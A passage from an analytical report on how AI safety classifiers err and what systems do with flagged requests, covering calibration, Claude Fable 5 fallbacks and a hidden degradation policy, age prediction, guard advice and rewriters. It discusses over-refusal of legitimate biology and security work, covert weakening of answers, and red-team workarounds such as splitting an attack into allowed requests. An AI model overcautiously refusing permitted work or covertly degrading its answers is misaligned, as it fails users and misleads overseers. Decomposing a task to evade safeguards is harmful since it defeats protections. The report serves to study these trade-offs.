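Each *z* is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means 50% and positive numbers mean harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives 2 (about 88%) and the second classifier gives −3 (about 5%). The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%, so the second classifier has lowered the estimate to below 50%.

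The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared roughly 109 exchanges for every one the system flagged. This many false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because each one only uses some computing. The probe's misses are more serious because the second classifier never checks the exchanges that the probe lets through.

Each training label applies to a whole conversation, even if the conversation turns harmful only partway through. If two conversations share a harmless opening and one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This lets the probe score the opening as harmless, and penalises it heavily for a confident alarm in a conversation that stays harmless.

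They compared four systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

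Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the table suggests that most of that drop has little to do with the new design. Their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The 2025 figure also came from a different policy and a different sample of traffic. The reduction in computation is much clearer. The evidence also suggests that robustness improved, but the last three rows of the table are based on eight discoveries in total.

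The 0.05% is also an average. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so scientists may still face a much higher rate than other users.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

Google's cascade, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), starts with a probe trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the rest to a Gemini model prompted to classify them. A high enough probe score can therefore flag a request on its own, whereas in Anthropic's system the second classifier contributes to every flag.

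Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best point, consulting Flash more often made the results worse. However, the margins of uncertainty were wide and overlapped for most settings.

What counts as a low error here depends on a choice of weights. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless questions about security. Their reasoning was that attacks are very rare, so the system should almost never flag ordinary users, while occasionally flagging a legitimate security question is acceptable. The results follow those priorities:

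| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% |

Flash flagged harmless security questions nearly 50 times as often as ordinary coding prompts. These questions included requests to explain a past breach or check code for vulnerabilities, so people who defend computer systems are the most likely to be denied an answer. The figures for conversations are less certain because they are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 conversations.

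The length of a prompt can cause errors as large as those caused by its subject. A probe scores every token, and those scores must be combined into one for the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested ways of doing this on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores flagged only 0.5% of the harmless prompts but missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A probe that relied on its highest scores missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts, because with so many tokens, some are likely to score high by accident. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 3% of the attacks.

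### When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

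Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or 8.7%. In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a share *t* of those and it flags a share *f* of harmless requests, then:

share of flags that are correct = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 66%. If harmful requests were ten times rarer and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, under 1% of flags would be correct.

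The cost rule can still justify running such a classifier, but its operators need to know what share of its flags are correct, and they can't work that out from the flag rate. A system that flags 0.05% of a million requests produces 500 flags, which could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Even if all of them were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, so a flag rate this low is good evidence that most users are unaffected. The low flag rate also limits how much harm the system can be catching. If 1,000 of those requests were harmful, the classifier would have missed at least half of them.

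### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A developer who sets a threshold by counting false positives on sample traffic doesn't need to know what the scores mean. Their meaning matters if the developer wants to apply the cost rule, which needs a real probability of harm, or to send only doubtful cases to a stronger model. In a cascade like Google's, the stronger model never reviews a wrong decision that the first classifier made with high confidence.

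The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts a classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of decisions that were right, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*N*) |accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*)|

Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 800 of 1,000 decisions have an average confidence of 97% but are right 87% of the time, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points.

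A second measure, the overconfident error rate, is the share of all decisions that are wrong and have a confidence above 90%. If a guard makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 60 of those errors have a confidence above 90%, the rate is 6%. Those 60 are also 60% of its errors, so it matters whether a figure is a share of all decisions or only of errors.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found them poorly calibrated. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for judging requests and 11.4% for judging replies, and several guards made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence. A single word could also change a guard's score greatly. The first LlamaGuard gave a blank request a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave a request containing only the word "unsafe"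 an 18.2% chance.

#### Rescaling the scores

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T*. With *T* = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. This brings the guard's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it doesn't change the order of the scores or correct any wrong decisions made at a threshold of 50%.

How well temperature scaling works seems to depend on the data used to choose *T*. Liu and colleagues chose it using XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks. For WildGuard, the best guard on requests, average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. For MD-Judge, the best on replies, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) chose *T* on half of a pool of examples and tested it on the other half, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu rescaled general-purpose models rather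 than dedicated guards, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer should fit *T* on the kind of traffic the guard will handle.

Hu's results also show how little we can learn about a classifier from its average calibration error (ECE). Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it gave nearly everything a high probability of being harmful.

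#### Strong classifiers with unreliable confidence

Guards have improved since 2024, but the best at sorting harmful from harmless text still aren't always the best calibrated. In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones. Their comparison included PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Four of the guards show the pattern:

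| Guard | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 23.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 19.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Qwen3Guard ranked harmful text above harmless text better than any other guard, but its confidence was the least reliable of these four, and it made substantially more overconfident errors than LLaDA-Guard. WildGuard almost matched LLaDA-Guard's F1 but flagged nearly twice as many harmless prompts.

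Lek and colleagues blame the way most guards are trained. A guard that only has to output "safe" or "unsafe" can rely on a few telling phrases. When they revealed prompts to WildGuard and Qwen3Guard a piece at a time, the estimated risk often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a phrase like "credit card details" appeared. The request can also influence how a guard judges the reply. When the researchers kept a safe reply fixed and replaced the safe request before it with an unsafe one, Qwen3Guard called the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and LLaDA-Guard did so 6 points more often.

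LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text and tries to fill them in twice, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is the difference in how well the two assumptions predict the actual words:

*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

Every hidden word contributes to this score, so one alarming phrase should count for less. Asking the same model directly for a verdict gave a lower F1 on all five benchmarks compared, which supports the idea. However, the method needs several passes through the model where an ordinary guard needs one, and Llama Guard 3 had about half its calibration error on PHTest (7.5% against 15.1%). Lek and colleagues also designed the winning guard themselves and tested it only on English text.

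Making a guard reason before its verdict may make its scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a label-only version of ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images. The reasoning guard in the same comparison put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, leaving almost nothing in between for a threshold to separate. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

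A classifier that is well calibrated on a benchmark can also be poorly calibrated in use, because harmful text is far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. LLaDA-Guard's conversion from score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common. Under that assumption, a 90% probability of harm means the text is nine times as likely to be unsafe as safe. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

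## What is done to a flagged request: refusal, a weaker model, hidden degradation or advice

How much harm a mistaken flag does depends on what the system does next. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the question about killing a Python process. If the system refuses, the user knows it and can rephrase or look the command up. If a weaker model answers instead, the user loses almost nothing, because any current chatbot can give the command. If the system secretly weakens the answer, the user might get a command that stops the main process but leaves the processes it started running, and would probably blame the computer. If the system passes the flag to the model as advice, the model can still identify the question as one about programming and answer it.

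| Response to a mistaken flag | What the user loses | Does the user know? | How the user can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Yes | Rephrase, or ask elsewhere |
| Visible switch to a weaker model | The difference between the two models | Yes | Retry, or report the mistake |
| Hidden degradation | Part of the answer, plus any time spent acting on it | No | Only by growing suspicious and checking elsewhere |
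| Restrictions on the whole account | Some topics and features, in every conversation | Only if notified | Prove that the guess was wrong |
| Advice to the model | Nothing if the model ignores the advice, and up to the whole answer if it doesn't | Not necessarily | Rephrase |

A milder response also changes where the threshold should be. If a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harmful request as a loss of 50, minimising expected loss means intervening when the probability of harm is above about 2%. If a wrong switch to a weaker model counts as a loss of only 0.2, because the user still gets a decent answer, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, or to 0.5% if the weaker model still lets through a fifth of the harm. The developer can then justify flagging many more harmless requests, so milder responses tend to make false positives more common, even though each one does less damage.

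### Claude Fable 5 and the visible fallback

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had made generally available before. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, and to distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This arrangement is called a fallback.

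Anthropic said that fallbacks happened in under 5% of sessions. Some of those must have been correct, so mistaken fallbacks affected an even smaller share. But the figure is an average, and biologists fared much worse than other users. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

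Anthropic took a similar approach to cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

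The fallback made such broad safeguards easier to accept. Anthropic called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and results in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 give some idea of the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its attempts. If those attempts had ended in refusal and the others had succeeded at Mythos 5's rate, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%, putting it 18 points behind Mythos 5 instead of less than four.

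Switching to Opus 4.8 still lowered Fable 5's score by more than the gap between the two models would suggest. If the attempts that switched had scored 82.7%, as Opus 4.8's attempts did in general, Fable 5 would have scored about 87%, which is 2.6 points above its actual score. That difference could be chance. The flagged tasks could also have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or a model may do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work.

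The fallback was automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who used the model through the standard programming interface (API) got a refusal by default, with a reason attached. They could opt in to automatic fallback or write their own. The same mistaken flag could therefore leave one user with a slightly weaker answer and another with none. If Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, this default may help explain why Fable 5 refused 99.4% of their rare-disease cases.

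When a flagged request is harmful, a fallback is riskier than a refusal because the person still gets whatever help the weaker model will provide. Anthropic accepts this because it aims to withhold the stronger model's additional capability. It reports that the later Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently flag them. Fallbacks also have a smaller drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that they made the overall system behave slightly worse on several measures of alignment, because the model taking over was less well aligned than the one it replaced.

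### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth restriction, on work towards building frontier language models, and users got no notice when it applied to them. Anthropic has since replaced the system card's description of this restriction, but the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original at length the day after the launch, in the blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

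The restriction covered requests about topics such as pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but the system would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. The wording doesn't make clear which of these methods were in use.

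Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had 30% of their requests affected if together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

This safeguard was designed to make answers less useful whenever it fired. The other steering methods in this report are meant to produce replies their designers consider good, so a wrong flag may do little damage if the reply is still acceptable. But if a university researcher asked why a training run kept crashing, and this safeguard's classifier mistook the project for frontier development, the researcher might get a plausible but poor diagnosis and spend two days acting on it.

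Degrading a model's abilities while it works can also have unintended effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in Mythos 5. The version it launched didn't increase apparent distress compared with the model without safeguards.

#### Why Anthropic hid it

The restriction and the decision to hide it had different justifications. Anthropic wanted the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it worried about most were also the most willing to break them.

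*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation from the company's developer account of why it kept the safeguard secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. According to the explanation, an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

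Telling users that a request was flagged helps attackers, because it shows them whether each attempt worked. Without a notice, they have to judge that from the quality of the answers, which is slower and less reliable. Anthropic tests its safeguards against an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to the model, learns when it has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. To withstand that kind of search, a classifier usually also has to block requests close to the forbidden ones, and more of those are harmless.

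So Anthropic was choosing between a few hidden mistakes and a larger number of visible ones. If the visible version flags ten times as many harmless requests, the hidden version harms users less overall only if each hidden mistake does less than ten times the harm of a visible one. A visible fallback might mean a minute's irritation and a somewhat weaker answer. A hidden one could easily do more than ten times that harm, as it would to the researcher who lost two days.

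The claim of very few false positives was also hard for outsiders to check. Without a notice, users whose requests were wrongly flagged had no way of knowing there was a mistake to report, since language models often give poor answers without any interference. Any machine-learning researcher who got a bad answer could therefore reasonably have wondered whether it was deliberate, including the great majority whose answers Anthropic had left alone.

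#### The objections and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected responses from researchers and policy experts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

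Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects depend on AI development.

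By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had reversed the policy. Requests flagged as frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. In its full statement, which the forum user frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the developer account explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives".

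The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about who may use the model for what. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. One user replying to the statement disliked having to stop, switch back to Fable and retry after each visible fallback. Another pointed out that visible fallbacks help people who test models, because they can now tell which model answered each prompt and filter their results accordingly.

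Anthropic had disclosed the hidden restriction from the start, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation didn't mention it. A disclosure that a technology news site can miss is a poor substitute for a notice on the affected answer.

### False positives after the reversal

The false positives increased before they decreased. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Some US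 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier added little direct protection in return for those extra false positives. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. The classifier did help settle a dispute with the government, but the cost rule leaves out that benefit if it counts only the harm from individual requests.

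On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, with most of the reduction in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. By the company's later standard, most of the original fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary, but the 85% figure doesn't measure what share of the remaining ones are mistaken.

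Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised cybersecurity ones. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The new cybersecurity safeguards block significantly less defensive coding work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. They also allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still block doing so in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

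A company's false positive count depends on how it defines the term. In its June and August posts, Anthropic used it for harmless requests that fall within the safety margin. The Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Under that definition, a company could reduce its count by widening what it intends to block, even if its classifier still blocked the same requests.

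Tests of over-refusal may miss these errors altogether. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% with the instructions used on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the figures include only the model's own refusals and leave out harmless questions that would trigger a classifier.

### ChatGPT's age prediction: a wrong guess with a remedy

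Some safeguards infer something about a user and apply it to everything that user does. ChatGPT, for example, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The evidence includes the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The prediction can override a date of birth the user has given.

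When the system classifies an account as a minor's, it moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, but some features are limited and the user sees less of certain kinds of content, such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Each restriction is milder than a refusal to answer, but a wrong prediction affects every later conversation until someone corrects it, whereas a mistaken fallback on Fable 5 might affect only one request or task.

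OpenAI emails users it moves in this way and shows them a prompt in ChatGPT. An adult can then verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

This remedy corrects the outcome for the person affected. Anthropic's arrangements for Fable 5 did less for that person. Users could click a thumbs-down on a fallback, send feedback from its coding tool or submit an appeal form for API requests, and Anthropic said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. That may spare later users the same mistake, but the person who reports it has already received the weaker answer. Anthropic's closer equivalent to age verification is a programme that gives vetted life scientists access with fewer biology restrictions,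 since it also replaces a guess based on behaviour with evidence of who someone is.

To regain their previous access, an adult mistaken for a minor has to give a face scan or an identity document to a third party, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI doesn't receive them, but some adults will still object, and others won't have suitable documents. A selfie check may also replace one estimate of age with another.

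OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on that page. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. If 60% of those adults verify their age, 27,000 regain full access and 18,000 remain restricted.

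OpenAI would learn from successful verifications that at least 27,000 of its predictions were wrong, but it would learn nothing from them about the 10,000 minors it missed, who have no reason to complain about being treated as adults. All appeals have this bias, because people report the mistakes that inconvenience them. A developer who adjusts a safeguard only in response to appeals will tend to loosen it, even if it already misses too much.

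### Giving the model the classifier's verdict as advice

A system can also leave the handling of a flagged request to the model. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard called GuardAdvisor that labels each request harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If the guard labels the request harmless, the model gets only the original request. Otherwise, the model gets the request with the explanation and answers under its usual rules.

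GuardAdvisor also comments on harmless requests that a model may handle badly. It might warn that the model can't look up live weather, or note that the odd spacing throughout a question is only noise.

#### The safety bound

Letting the model overrule the guard creates a risk that a blocking system doesn't have. Huang and colleagues bound it with a simple argument. The two systems behave identically when the guard raises no flag. When it does, the blocking system always refuses, so its risk is zero. The advised model breaks the safety policy with a probability of at most *β*. Therefore:

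risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + *β* × probability of a flag

Risk here ranges from 0 (a reply that complies with the policy) to 1. If the guard flags 1% of requests and *β* is 10%, advice raises the average risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a single request that the guard is certain to flag, the increase could reach 10 percentage points.

The bound is reassuring only if *β* is small, and Huang and colleagues don't measure *β*. They show how to estimate it from a sample of flagged requests. If a sample of 1,000 requests produced no violations, their formula would establish with 95% confidence that *β* is below about 4.3%. That would be an average over requests like those in the sample, and a particular kind of attack could succeed much more often.

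They do give a theoretical reason to expect a small *β*, which is that a specific explanation of the danger makes the opening words of a refusal more likely. But an explanation could have the same effect after a mistaken flag. A model that always follows the guard's advice has a *β* of zero, but it also refuses every harmless request the guard flags, as a blocking system would. Advice therefore helps only if the model can distinguish the guard's correct warnings from its mistaken ones.

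Of the million requests in the previous section, the classifier flagged 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose the model treats these flags as advice, and ignores 80% of the mistaken warnings and 10% of the correct ones. Compared with blocking every flagged request, it would answer 7,992 more harmless requests and 95 more harmful ones. Advice is then better than blocking if answering a harmful request is less than about 84 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which might be true for most topics but clearly isn't for nerve agents.

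#### What the experiments measured

GuardAdvisor correctly labelled 95.1% of harmless test requests and 86.0% of harmful ones, with an explanation that fitted the label. Llama Guard 3 correctly labelled more of the harmful requests (96.1%) but only 57.1% of the harmless ones. With GuardAdvisor, about one harmful request in seven would therefore reach the model without a correct warning, and neither blocking nor advice can help with a request the guard has misjudged as harmless.

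The researchers also asked a judge model to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice. The comparison used requests containing noise (robustness) and requests that tested whether the model admits its limits (honesty). Ties make up the remainder:

| Source of the advice | Robustness: advised answer preferred | Robustness: original preferred | Honesty: advised answer preferred | Honesty: original preferred |
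|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 44.1% |

Advice from GPT-4o worsened answers to noisy requests more often than it improved them. Advice can therefore do harm even when it comes from a strong model and the answering model does not have to follow it.

None of these comparisons tests whether a model can recover from a mistaken flag, which is the design's main attraction. Huang and colleagues give two worked examples of such recovery. In one, advice turns a creative request towards romantic writing that isn't explicit, and in the other it leads to a factual answer about reproductive health. A direct test would count how many wrongly flagged harmless requests the advised model answered properly.

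The slowdown is small. When 0.1% to 10% of requests were harmful, the system took about 2% to 10% longer on average. At the higher rates of harmful requests, most of the increase came from the model processing flagged requests again.

### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in 2025, reduces the need to guess why someone is asking. Older safety training taught a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse, whereas safe-completion training scores the model's reply. It penalises replies that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards other replies for being helpful. A refusal can earn some of that reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. ALTSTEER's second vector is meant to produce a similar kind of reply by changing the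 model's activations.

The o3 model answered the pyrotechnics request for an apparent engineer and refused it for an apparent attacker. A model trained on safe completions could give both the general principles and safety standards, but leave out the details needed to build the device. Mistaking the engineer for an attacker would then matter much less, because both would get nearly the same answer. Yuan and colleagues report that the method made the models safer, particularly on requests with both good and bad uses, and more helpful. The remaining safety failures were also less severe.

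Even when the model has judged the intent correctly, its safe answer leaves out details that the engineer may need for a legitimate project. The model also still has to infer what its answer would enable, and if it overestimates the danger, it will remove useful information. Unless it mentions the omission, the user may take the answer to be complete, as with hidden degradation, although here nobody meant to conceal anything.

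When a request really is harmful, partial help gives the person more than a refusal would. Tests of Fable 5.1 show how such help can go too far, although they weren't tests of OpenAI's method. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it wouldn't name an injection dose but described specific ways to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Some people would consider the injection reply correct, since advice on safer injecting can prevent deaths.

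Answers that are safe individually can also be combined into an attack. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. In ten sessions they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a class of vulnerability or writing a small utility, without revealing the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, so the additional harm was probably small. But there would have been little reason for a safeguard that judged each answer separately to block any of them.

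## Rewriters that revise answers according to written principles

A rewriter changes an answer after the model has drafted it, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches the model to write an acceptable answer from the start. Bai and colleagues introduced a loop in which a model criticises its own draft under a written principle and then revises it. They kept the revisions as training data, but a system could also show them to the user. In their example, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The model then criticises the draft because this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revision advises against it. They sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions.

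A scoring model trained on human preferences rated each successive revision as less harmful but also less helpful, so a developer who measured only harm would always see a reason to revise again. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. With large models this worked almost as well, so a critique may not be the reason for the changes that follow it, which limits what readers can learn about a revision from its critique.

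### Revising while the user waits

More recent systems run the loop before the user sees anything. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, give a model the whole list of principles and ask it to follow them in its draft. The same model then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it criticises and revises the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged. For *n* principles with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the gate is:

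revise if min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>) < 3

The gate saves computation and spares good answers from needless revision, which Bell and colleagues warn can damage them. But because the gate depends on the lowest score, it revises more good answers as the list of principles grows. Suppose the model wrongly gives a good answer a low score on each principle 3% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. The system then revises 3% of good answers with one principle and about 26% with ten (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>).

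Bell and colleagues report that the method made several models follow the principles more closely and was particularly good at reducing rare, serious violations. It had no significant effect on scores on GSM8K or MMLU, a collection of exam questions. But their main measure was whether answers conformed to the principles, so a revision that followed a principle but misled the user would count as a success.

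### How a correct answer becomes misleading

In an invented case, someone writes that their sister, who is allergic to peanuts, has just eaten a biscuit and now has hives and is wheezing. She has an adrenaline pen with her. They ask whether she should take an antihistamine first and wait to see if it helps.

The draft correctly tells them that she should use the pen now and they should call an ambulance, because an antihistamine may ease the hives but won't open her airways.

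The system then checks the draft against a principle like one in the *Reflect* examples, under which the assistant should keep clear limits on its role because it isn't a medical expert, and suggest consulting human experts. The critique is that the draft gives a firm medical instruction about someone no doctor has examined. In the revision, the assistant explains that allergic reactions vary, that antihistamines can help with symptoms, that some people also need adrenaline, and that a doctor can advise on what is right for her.

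Every statement in the revision is true, but the person asked whether to try an antihistamine and wait, and they could easily conclude from the revision that waiting is fine. It mentions antihistamines first, makes adrenaline sound optional and leaves out the word "now".

A rewriter can go wrong in at least four ways, and variations on this case illustrate them:

| Error | How it could happen here |
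|---|---|
| Finding fault where there is none | The critique objects to a firm instruction that the emergency justifies. |
| Applying the wrong principle | The system judges emergency advice by a principle about deferring to professionals, when one about preventing serious harm matters more. |
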